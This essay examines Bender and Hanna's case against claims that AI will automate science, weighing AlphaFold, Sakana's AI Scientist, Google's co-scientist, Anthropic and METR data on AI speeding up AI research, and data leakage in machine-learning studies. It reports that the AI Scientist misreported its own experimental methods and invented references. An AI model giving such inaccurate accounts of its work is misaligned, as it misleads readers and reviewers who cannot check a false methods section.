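# Bender and Hanna's case against claims that AI will automate or accelerate science

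## What Bender and Hanna argue about AI in science

Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* (May 2025) is a polemic against the way companies sell artificial intelligence. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington and co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced "stochastic parrots", a phrase that critics of chatbots use. Hanna is a sociologist, formerly of Google's Ethical AI team, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. The book discusses science in part of the fifth of its seven chapters, "Artifice or Intelligence? AI Hype in Art, Journalism, and Science". It went to press in late 2024, as Walters (2025) points out in *The ouroboros of hype*, a friendly review, so it could not cover anything AI systems did afterwards.

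The two also host a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. It began in 2022 as a livestream in which they critiqued a long blog post by a Google researcher, and the book keeps the podcast's mocking tone. The episode most relevant to science is *Science Is a Human Endeavor*, recorded in April 2024 with the psychologist Molly Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri. Bender has kept writing on the subject since the book. The source of a claim matters because reviewers have faulted the book for leaving out things that she and Hanna discussed elsewhere.

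A large language model (LLM) is the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Its makers train it on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Bender calls it a "synthetic text extruding machine" to deny that it means or understands what it writes. An "AI scientist" is a system meant to carry out research with little or no human help, from choosing a question to writing the paper. On the podcast, Hanna read out the Nobel Turing Challenge's goal for 2050, which is software that defines research questions, generates hypotheses, plans and runs experiments, checks the results and starts again, all well enough to deserve a Nobel Prize.

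Bender and Hanna reject the promise that AI is about to do science for us, for example by curing cancer or solving climate change. They argue that this promise misdescribes both the software and science. They do accept some uses of machine learning. In the first chapter, they say that some applications, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look, are worthwhile because they are well scoped, well tested and built on suitable data.

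Bender and Hanna make four arguments against claims that AI will automate or accelerate science. First, "AI" is not one technology, so one product's success is not evidence that another will work. Second, the text an LLM produces carries no meaning, and no author is accountable for it. Third, the results are unreliable. Meta's science model Galactica was public for only three days in 2022, during which researchers shared examples of its fake citations. Fourth, science is a human practice carried out by communities with particular standpoints, which automation would narrow.

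### "AI" is not one technology

Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term, used when sellers can profit from making a product seem humanlike. Nobody sells calculators as AI, even though they far outdo people at arithmetic. Bender and Hanna prefer to ask what a given program automates, and they sort the products into five types: programs that make decisions (such as who gets bail or a loan), that classify (such as identifying a face), that recommend, that transcribe or translate, and that generate text or images. Calling them all AI, they argue, makes each look cleverer than it is. If a photo editor and a chatbot seem to run on the same "intelligence", people will trust that intelligence with other jobs too.

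The first chapter makes this point about products in general. Bender (2026) extends it to a scientific tool in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*. She counts programs that predict protein shapes, chess programs, translation software and LLMs as separate systems, each built for its own purpose, even where some use similar components.

On the podcast she gave an example of what happens when researchers forget this. She and Hanna had found a review of ChatGPT's uses in dentistry whose abstract credited it with reading dental X-rays. They traced the claim to another review, which covered image-analysis programs. The dentistry authors had treated "AI" and "ChatGPT" as the same thing. (Many chatbots do now accept images, but that does not rescue the inference.)

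AlphaFold is the obvious test of the argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Predicting that shape from the amino acid sequence is very hard. By 2018, according to Scientific American, genetic databases listed roughly 200 million proteins, but researchers had confirmed the structures of only about 150,000. AlphaFold, from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, won a prediction contest by a wide margin. Its second version then produced highly accurate structures for the remaining proteins. In October 2024 its leaders, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

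People who expect ChatGPT or its successors to solve great problems because AlphaFold did are assuming that the chatbots share whatever made AlphaFold succeed. Calling both "AI" is no evidence that they do. In posts from 2026, Bender calls this sort of habit "wishcasting": people defend AI by pointing to results from fields outside their own that somebody marketed as the work of "AI". Her remedy is to name the particular technology, so that a biologist who talks about a protein model has no need to defend chatbots too.

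AlphaFold fits the argument well so far, but the book does not mention its success. The physicist Suvrat Raju (2025), in *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science*, finds it inexplicable that a discussion of AI and science should leave out the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He does agree with much of what Bender and Hanna write about companies, and thinks "con" is a fair word for software that supposedly predicts how people will behave. An openly hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, also complains that the book passes over past discoveries. A favourable review in *Science* conceded more than the book does, crediting AI with "promising capabilities" in research. Burns (2025), who defends Bender and Hanna in *The Silicon Illusion*, regrets that concession.

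The press date is a weak excuse, because the main AlphaFold paper appeared in 2021 and Bender and Hanna were still writing in late 2024, when the prize was in the news.

They had discussed AlphaFold on the podcast six months before the prize. Bender objected to the phrase "AI tools" but accepted that automated pattern matching suits some scientific problems, and gave AlphaFold as an example. She said scientists had carefully curated a large dataset linking amino acid sequences to structures, and a program could look for patterns in it and propose a good starting point for the next protein. She added that her guests might know the details better. Crockett then cited a commentary in *Nature Biotechnology* in which Jennifer Listgarten treats AlphaFold as an extremely rare case, because the data happened to suit what that class of model can do and most scientific problems are not like that.

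Crockett did not list the features that made AlphaFold a special case, but some are easy to see. AlphaFold had one kind of input, one kind of output, and many thousands of answers that laboratories had already confirmed. It also had a contest in which judges could score a prediction against a known structure. A critique on the website of 4S, the scholarly society for science studies, describes AlphaFold as a way of doing science "epistemically suited to contests". A researcher studying why a disease spreads in one town and not the next has none of these features to work with.

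The podcast only partly answers Raju's criticism. It shows that Bender had a consistent account of AlphaFold before the prize, and that AlphaFold's success does not contradict her view of chatbots. But the book is still inadequate for readers who want to know whether AI can help science, because they need to hear about the best case, not just spell-checkers and radiology software.

Raju also objects that thousands of scientists use machine-learning models every day, in fields from particle physics to biology. That is hard to reconcile with "extremely rare", unless the phrase covers only breakthroughs on AlphaFold's scale. Crockett seems to have meant something like this, since she said in the same conversation that she uses machine learning in her own research and could point to many useful examples.

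Raju also mentions that AlphaFold drew on algorithms researchers first developed for processing language. Bender's remark about similar components leaves room for this, but the overlap weakens the claim that success in one area is no evidence about another. AlphaFold's accuracy is some reason to think that methods from one field can work in another, and that progress on one kind of system may help with a different kind, though it is no reason to believe what a chatbot writes about a protein.

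The book's five types are also dated. A single chatbot now translates, classifies, writes code and answers questions, so it covers several of them. "Built for its own purpose" still describes AlphaFold, but it describes an LLM poorly.

The same argument also limits the evidence Bender and Hanna can use. If AlphaFold's success is not evidence of what chatbots can do, then a chatbot's fabrications are not evidence against AlphaFold, and Galactica's failure in 2022 is weak evidence about systems that engineers built differently years later. Bender and Hanna have a good objection to using one system's results as evidence about another. That objection does not apply to what LLMs have done themselves, such as the new mathematical proofs that *"The AI Con" Con* cites against the book. To dismiss those proofs, Bender and Hanna need an argument about LLMs in particular.

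### Text without meaning

That argument comes from Bender's work in linguistics, and it turns on the difference between form and meaning. The form of language is its words and the patterns they make. Its meaning, as she uses the term, depends on what a speaker intends to get across. The book sets the argument out in a long passage that readers have copied onto Goodreads' page *The AI Con Quotes*. In steps, it goes like this:

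1. To understand a sentence is to work out what its author was trying to convey. Readers do this by drawing on context they share with the author, and by imagining the mind behind the text.
2. Children learn what words refer to through joint attention, in which child and caregiver attend to the same thing and each knows that the other does. Babies do not learn a language from television or radio alone.
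3. An LLM has no experience of its own and so cannot engage with another mind in this way. It models only the distribution of words in text.
4. That distribution contains nothing from which to work out what anyone intended.
5. An LLM therefore has information about which words are similar and which are likely to appear where, and it has no access to meaning.

Bender and Hanna also argue that people resist the conclusion because they habitually imagine a mind behind fluent text, even when there is none. Bender traces this to ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked that people treated it as though it understood them.

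The important question for science is what the book's conclusion about meaning implies about the truth of an LLM's output. In a November 2024 lecture, Bender said that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the program to a Magic 8 ball, as The Student Life reported in *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. This claim is much stronger than the book's conclusion about meaning and does not follow from it. A calculator intends and understands nothing, yet its answers are not right by chance, as Bender and Hanna's own remark about calculators shows.

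Raju uses chess to challenge the step from form to meaning. A chess game can be written as a list of moves, each giving the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so "d2d4" is the advance of White's queen's pawn. Suppose researchers train a model only on such lists. Its vocabulary has no word for "pawn" or "queen", and its training data includes no boards. If it still proposes legal moves in new games, Raju argues, it must have acquired some understanding of chess, however limited and unlike ours. It cannot have memorised the answers, because after a few moves there are far more possible positions than games in any training set.

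Researchers have run this experiment, first on a small scale with chess and then in more detail with the board game Othello. In the Othello work, they also looked inside the model and found that it had developed an internal representation of the game, though it had trained only on written records of play.

This is a problem for the book's argument. Move records are pure form, yet a model trained only on them developed an internal representation of the game. Learning patterns among symbols can therefore yield more than knowledge of which symbols go together. Bender also writes in her 2026 article that claims about an LLM's "capabilities" lack support without a theory of how the system does better than chance. The internal representation meets that demand by providing such a theory, though only for one small model.

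It is less clear how far the Othello result applies to LLMs. In Othello, the rules and the list of moves completely determine the position, so the records contain everything about the board. Writing about cells or galaxies leaves most things out, and some of it is wrong. A model may learn a good deal about the world from text, but the Othello experiment doesn't show how much.

Raju tries to strengthen the argument by counting possible token sequences. A modern LLM has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, so six tokens in a row can form more than 100,000^6, or 10^30, different sequences. That is far more than all the sentences anyone has ever written. Raju is right that a model that responds sensibly to long inputs cannot be reciting its training data, but this rules out only copying. Bender's view is that the model recombines patterns, and even a crude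 autocomplete can do that and produce a sentence nobody has written before. Raju's argument therefore rests mainly on the evidence from inside the Othello model.

None of this addresses what Bender says about intent either. She could accept the Othello result in full and still hold that an LLM means nothing by its sentences, because a program that tracks the discs on a board is not telling anyone anything. Raju grants that LLMs make many mistakes and have a poor grasp of physical dynamics. He and Bender partly mean different things by "understanding". Bender's sense requires another mind, while Raju's requires only that the model represent its subject well enough to get things right.

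Raju's sense is the relevant one for most research. A chemist who asks a program which of forty compounds to test first wants a good answer, whether or not the program meant it, and can check it in the laboratory.

Another gap in the argument is its assumption that an LLM has only the distribution of words to learn from. *"The AI Con" Con* objects that Bender and Hanna consider only text prediction and ignore the later training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. In a passage about hidden labour, Bender herself describes one form of this training, in which workers or users rate a model's outputs and developers use the ratings to adjust it. These ratings give the model information that was not in the original text about which answers people judged good, though this is very different from a parent and child looking at the same dog.

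The argument from meaning is much stronger when the evidence is supposed to come from people. Some researchers have proposed "silicon samples", which are LLM answers that stand in for the answers of human subjects in political surveys and psychological experiments. In a passage copied on Goodreads, Bender and Hanna call the idea ludicrous because these samples are not people. The objection matters here because these studies are about human minds, and an LLM doesn't have one. An LLM might reproduce the averages of old surveys quite well, but researchers run a new survey to find out what people think now, and the LLM hasn't been given those answers.

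Peer reviewers vouch for their judgement of someone else's work, which an LLM cannot do. The book cites a Stanford study of reviews for computer science conferences, which found that between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of those written after ChatGPT's release contained text that an LLM had probably produced or substantially changed.

Bender develops this point about accountability most fully in her 2026 article, though her cases there come from government and war. One is Albania's 2025 decision to let a chatbot decide public tenders. She argues that when officials hand a decision to software, responsibility becomes harder to trace but is "no less present". The same must hold in science, where a researcher who signs a paper that an LLM drafted, or submits a review that it wrote, still has to answer for every claim in it.

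## The case that AI can do research and speed up science

People who expect AI to speed up science seldom write their reasoning out in full, but most of them seem to accept something like this argument:

1. Research divides into steps, such as choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, running an experiment, analysing the data and writing up the result.
2. Software can do each of these steps, or soon will.
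3. Engineers can join the steps into a loop, so that one experiment's results lead to the next hypothesis without a person in between.
4. Once the loop works, many copies of it can run at once.
5. Therefore discoveries will come much faster than they do now.

The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano made a version of this case in 2021, when he proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge. Hanna read out the challenge's goal for 2050 on the podcast. Kitano treats discovery as a search through an enormous number of possible hypotheses. He argues that people search badly because they have biases and can read only a small fraction of the literature. He thinks software could generate and test hypotheses in bulk, including ones no scientist would think worth trying. He hopes it will find a different way of making discoveries, and his argument doesn't require it to think like a scientist. A proof that LLMs do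 not understand things as people do would therefore do little to weaken his case.

Company leaders now talk about much shorter periods. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, according to *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) by the research group MIT FutureTech. The group is ambivalent about the size of such predicted speed-ups but thinks the direction is right, because the use of AI models in nearly every field of science has grown almost exponentially for over a decade. But for most of that decade the models cannot have been chatbots, so by Bender's argument about the word "AI", this growth is weak evidence about LLMs.

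### The AI Scientist

The best-known attempt to automate the whole loop is a system called the AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with academic researchers, among them Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia. It works only on machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program and nobody needs a laboratory. The system contains no new model. As Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* explains, it is a pipeline that passes work to existing LLMs such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet:

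1. Researchers give it a broad topic. It searches the literature, generates hypotheses and discards those that are not new.
2. It plans an experiment to test a surviving idea and writes the code.
3. It runs the code, then analyses and plots the data.
4. It writes the paper.
5. It reviews its own draft for flaws, as a peer reviewer would.

Sakana released the first version of its AI Scientist in a 2024 preprint and put the cost at about $15 a paper. In *The AI Scientist*, a lesson from their online course on LLMs, the biologist Carl Bergstrom and the information scientist Jevin West point out that the system misreported the methods of its own experiments, and that a reader without specialist knowledge could easily miss the mistakes. This is a worse fault than a wrong conclusion, because readers can often tell that a conclusion doesn't follow if the methods are reported accurately, but they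 can't check it against a false methods section.

Bergstrom and West also say that LLMs do not reason or synthesise evidence at all, but one program's bad reporting cannot establish that. They would have a separate objection even to a system that wrote rigorous papers, because they don't regard papers as the product of science.

The system has since improved. The first version started from code templates that people had written, and a later one worked without them. With the organisers' prior agreement, the team submitted three of the later version's papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers accepted one paper, and the team withdrew it as planned. A study in *Nature* later described the system and the test.

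Passing peer review was less impressive than it sounds, because workshops have lower standards than the main conference. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who did not work on the study, told Scientific American that this one accepted 70 percent of submissions. At that rate, two of every three ordinary submissions would be accepted on average, so the AI Scientist did slightly worse than its human competitors, though three papers are too few to conclude much. Clune himself called the papers "okay but not great". They contained invented references and duplicated figures and lacked rigour, so Bergstrom and West's criticism still had some merit.

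The system's speed and low cost are harder to dismiss. It produced a passable paper in about 15 hours for around $140, while a graduate student might need a semester for a first workshop paper. Clune expects a period of "slop and garbage" that peer review will have to cope with, followed by systems that are far better at science than people are. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing in London, expects people to keep scrutinising the work and contributing to it.

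GPT-4o is also an old model now. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, reports results on CORE-Bench, a test of whether a model can reproduce a paper's findings using the original researchers' code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. This is real progress in handling code and results carefully, which the early AI Scientist did poorly, but it does not show that a system will describe its own new experiments accurately.

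### AI co-scientist, Kosmos and the slow steps

Google's AI co-scientist automates less of the research process. It reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, and people test them. Its most famous result came from two professors at Imperial College London, José Penadés and Tiago Costa, who study how bacteria acquire DNA. They describe it in a podcast interview, rebroadcast as Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*.

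A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. Its head, called a capsid, holds its DNA, and its tail attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Certain stretches of bacterial DNA can spread by using phages. One family of them carries genes for its own capsids but none for tails, and a capsid can't infect anything without a tail. Yet this family turns up in many species of bacteria, and Penadés wanted to know how it got there.

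Penadés's team had found the answer before they used Google's system. When the host cell bursts, it releases capsids with no tails. Outside the cell, these capsids pick up loose tails from various phages, and the kind of tail determines which species a capsid can enter. Penadés says his team missed this for years because they assumed that whatever came out of an infected cell was already a complete, infective particle.

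Costa's laboratory had been trying AI co-scientist on a different problem, and Penadés saw a chance to test it on a question whose answer he knew but had not published. They gave the system the question and a little background, but not their new data. One of its top hypotheses was that the capsids might interact with tails from different phages. The output also recommended examining two proteins, the adapter and the connector, which the team already knew were key.

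However, Penadés says that the output contained only "the final picture" and did not explain how capsids and tails come together. It also lacked many of the new ideas in the team's paper. The system had a good deal of published work to start from. Biologists had long known that tails determine which bacteria a phage infects and that phages produce too many tails. In 2023 Penadés's group had published a paper whose title said that these elements steal phage tails to spread. The remaining step was to see that this could happen outside the cell, with tails from many phages, and the output included only part of that idea.

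Scientists had already found the answer through experiments, and the system produced a similar idea from a literature that already held most of the pieces. The podcast's host makes it sound as if the system solved a mystery that people could not, saying that the answer had eluded human scientists for years and that the system reached it from the literature alone. The system's suggestion was still useful. A graduate student who made it after a few days' reading would have impressed any supervisor, and it impressed Penadés. The system also proposed that the DNA might spread by direct transfer between bacteria, a route his team had not been pursuing and has begun to test.

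Costa's original problem is more typical of research, because nobody knew the answer. He asked how that kind of direct transfer begins, which biologists have not understood for 70 years. The system returned five hypotheses, and Costa realised that testing even the top one would take many months. So software that makes ideas easier to produce may leave a laboratory with a longer queue of experiments.

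Kosmos, released by Edison Scientific in 2025, automates more of the work. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal. It then alternates between reading papers and writing code to analyse the data, for up to 12 hours, before writing a report. Even so, Edison says that clinical trials remain the slow step in developing new treatments. Anthropic similarly concedes in its essay that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

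Anthropic connects this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose that a drug takes ten years to develop and that six of those are trials. If AI reduced everything else to no time at all, development would still take six years, which is less than twice as fast. For a tenfold speed-up like the one Amodei forecasts, the steps that AI cannot accelerate must take up no more than a tenth of the original time.

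Proponents can reply that I have applied the law only to how long one drug takes. A laboratory could run more projects side by side, so the number of discoveries per year might rise a lot even if each still took years. Anthropic also suggests that AI might make trials themselves more productive. But parallel trials need more patients, money and staff, which copying software doesn't provide.

### AI research as the test case

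Research on AI itself avoids most of these delays because its experiments run on computers, and it is the field where proponents have the most evidence. They also care about it because, if AI improves AI, the improved systems could do more of the next round of research, and Anthropic expects the skills involved to transfer to the rest of science.

Anthropic's essay uses the company's own data. In May 2026 its LLM, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the latest model as they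 would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

One of its experiments bears directly on whether software can run the loop. The question was whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic measured success between a floor, the weak model's own performance, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers:

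share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, recovered 97 percent. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. That is roughly ten times the 80 hours two people work in a normal week, but proponents are counting on exactly this ability to buy hundreds of hours of research at once. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

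Anthropic says judgment is still the weak point, and it also tried to measure it. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful turn, showed models the work up to that moment, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. In April 2026, the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model the previous November. This sample favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had made mistakes. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

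Companies that sell AI have an obvious incentive to report that it is useful, so outside assessments matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its conclusions. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

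The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its predictions sharply because of this assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it has historically. (In multiplicative terms, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

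Their forecasts have erred in both directions, first too fast and then too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. But less than three months before the November update, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. Since METR's assessment was their biggest reason for the change, their new forecast adds little independent support to that assessment.

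Another piece of evidence comes from OpenAI, which published a measure called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, for 13 of its models. It shows how well a model predicts text that it has not trained on. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures, which OpenAI had measured on its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times faster.

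The drop is large, but its cause is unclear. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of ordinary human research all at once. The curve bends at about the time of a March 2026 model that OpenAI's president described in similar terms. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a blogger, offers a related explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced training by reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, when coding agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling in late 2025, perhaps because the same technique began to work well there later. METR attributes 80 percent to AI only tentatively, so these explanations remain possible.

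Pretraining loss also doesn't measure scientific ability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems.

The speed-up might also reinforce itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which produces better AI. Davidson was most impressed by how much labour recent models had added. But he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

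I put more weight on the experiments and the METR assessment than on the loss curve. Together they make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research now, though the size of the speedup is very uncertain. They are weaker evidence about biology or medicine, where an experiment may take months and there is often no agreed score to improve.

### Which premises Bender and Hanna reject

The book answers hopes for AI in science partly by citing a failed attempt to use LLMs for research. *"The AI Con" Con* replies that this proves nothing, just as early failures to build an aeroplane did not prove that people would never fly. The reply is correct as far as it goes, and the AI Scientist's progress since 2024 illustrates it well. But inventors also failed for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, and those failures were a sign that the machines were impossible. Telling the two kinds of failure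 apart requires either a reason why the thing cannot work or evidence that it has begun to work.

In *AGI*, a podcast episode about *AI 2027*, Bender and Hanna (2025) ridicule the idea of AI that does AI research, and Hanna flatly denies that AI can completely automate it. *AI 2027* says that readers who doubt that AI understands anything may substitute "behaves as if it understands". Bender calls this an attempt to get around the fact that LLMs are synthetic text extruding machines. She says it matters a great deal whether people believe the output or recognise it as synthetic text.

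It matters much less when the output is code that trains a model than when it is an essay or a medical opinion, because a researcher can run the code and time it. Bender and Hanna would have a stronger case against the AI companies' evidence if they attacked the measurements, and Anthropic's redactions give them good grounds to do so. They returned to the subject in November 2026 in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 episode *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, which lists Anthropic's essay among its references and directs listeners back to the episode on *AI 2027*.

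Bender and Hanna most clearly reject the premise that software can do each step of research, because they think nobody means or is accountable for what an LLM writes. They also reject the idea that research is just a series of steps. They see science as a practice of human communities, so they think a research loop without people would leave out part of it even if every step worked. They also deny that more output would mean faster discovery. They don't need to deny that many copies of an LLM can run at once, which is part of why LLM-written peer reviews worry them.

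## Whether AI research results are valid and can be checked

Four months before *The AI Con* came out, Bender debated LLMs in print with scientists who use them every day. The debate appeared in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025), for which Binz, Alaniz and colleagues invited four groups of researchers to give their views and respond to one another.

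The cognitive scientist Eric Schulz and five colleagues argue that working with an LLM is much like working with a research assistant or a doctoral student. Assistants also make mistakes, and some plagiarise or fabricate. Science already has rules for this. Researchers should check information whatever its source, cite it properly and answer for what they publish. Schulz's group report better drafts and code in their own laboratories since they began using LLMs, though they admit their experience may be biased. They had GPT-4 write the first draft of their contribution from meeting notes.

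Bender wrote the opposing piece with Bergstrom and West, the critics of the AI Scientist. They reply that an LLM is a tool and not an assistant, because people can take responsibility for mistakes and learn from them. They call LLMs overhyped and expect machine-aided science to do better with many small models. Researchers would build each one for a single task, test it on that task, and be able to see why its output varies. They particularly dislike LLM-written literature reviews. A scholar reads papers and draws claims from them, whereas an LLM generates a claim and then predicts which citations usually go with such text. (That describes a model working from memory. Kosmos and Google's AI co-scientist look up papers before they write, although they can still misreport them.)

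Schulz's group replies that people like LLMs because one tool does many jobs, and that few jobs justify the time it takes to build and learn a specialised one. A third group, led by the psychologist Marco Marelli, adds that specialised tools also make mistakes.

Everyone in the exchange agrees that people must check the output, but they disagree about how much work that takes. Bender's group point out that no published study had measured how long researchers take to check an LLM's output, or how well they do it under pressure. Marelli's group warn that checking may use up the time the LLM saved. This objection is better than the one about meaning because it applies regardless of what an LLM understands. It has also held up better than complaints about particular errors, such as the one in the article's introduction that the best models still failed to multiply two four-digit numbers unless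 they wrote code to do it.

### Data leakage and reproducibility

Schulz's group explain the problem of reproducibility in more detail than Bender's group, who mention randomness and closed models only in passing. While revising a paper, Schulz's group found that they could no longer reproduce their own results, probably because the company behind the LLM had changed it. Another team failed to replicate its ChatGPT and GPT-4 results after three months. Schulz's group recommend open models, which researchers can run themselves and identify by version. Bender and Hanna stress the failure of Galactica, but its fake citations illustrate a different problem, because they would still be fake if the program produced the same ones every time.

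The full reproducibility argument comes from the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, and it is mostly not about LLMs. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), they call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct. A study can therefore fail their definition even if rerunning its code gives the same result.

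The error they found everywhere is data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. Suppose researchers train a model to spot a disease in scans and test it on 100 scans it has not seen, but 60 of those scans come from patients whose other scans were in the training data. The model recognises these patients and gets all 60 right. On the 40 scans from new patients, it gets only 24 right. The researchers report 84 percent accuracy, but a doctor using the model on new patients can expect 60 percent.

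Leakage can also come from the choice of inputs. One study predicted high blood pressure using data that included whether the patient took drugs for it.

Kapoor and Narayanan found reviews reporting leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields, listed on Princeton University's page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. These totals don't give an error rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had already found problems. Rates vary widely between reviews. One found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers on law, and another in 18 of 122 on neuroimaging. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that the total is a vast underestimate, since systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the studies sampled.

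Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars, where complex models seemed to do far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every paper that reported this advantage had leakage. Once they corrected it, the complex models did not do meaningfully better. The errors were in the code and data, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers.

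AI now does very well at rerunning published code and confirming the results, but an analysis with data leakage will still pass that check. A checker also has to know the subject well enough to judge whether the test data resemble the cases the paper makes claims about. If an AI system that does research misreports its methods, as the first AI Scientist did, readers have even less information for judging its results.

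The survey also poses a problem for Bender's group, because it covers predictive models that researchers train for a particular task, which is roughly what the group recommends in place of LLMs. These specialised tools clearly need just as much checking. The civil war case does support the group's preference for simple, interpretable models, since the simplest model performed as well as the rest.

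### DeepMind's crystals and the robot laboratory

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. GNoME, a pattern-matching tool rather than an LLM, proposes arrangements of atoms and predicts whether each would be stable, meaning it would not break down into other compounds. DeepMind listed about 380,000 of the crystals as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, so its predictions had some value.

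On their podcast in April 2024, Bender and Hanna discussed a critique by Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Cheetham and Seshadri asked whether the proposed compounds were credible, useful and novel, and found none that met all three conditions. Hanna's summary makes it sound as though they had tested all 380,000 compounds, but they examined a random sample, so others on the list could still meet the conditions. As a rule of thumb, finding none in a random sample of *n* is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. If the sample were 300, up to about 1 percent of the list, or 3,800 compounds, could still qualify.

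The demand for usefulness is partly a dispute about the word "material". Cheetham and Seshadri think DeepMind should have written "crystalline inorganic compounds", because a material has a demonstrated use. Bender adds that usefulness depends on somebody's purpose. They are right about the word, but a list of compounds that nobody has made could not meet that standard. Doubts about credibility and novelty are more damaging, because DeepMind said it was discovering new crystals that could exist.

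Cheetham thinks the general method probably works quite well but should start from a specific need. He says nobody has time to go through 2.2 million possibilities. Spending one minute on each would take about 36,700 hours, or 18 years of full-time work. A minute is only enough to glance at a formula, and someone would still have to make the compound.

Robots might do that part. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, mixes and heats powders, measures the product and chooses what to try next without human involvement. Its builders reported in 2023 that it had tried to make 58 compounds in 17 days and succeeded with 41, which they described as new. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to try every compound on DeepMind's shorter list.

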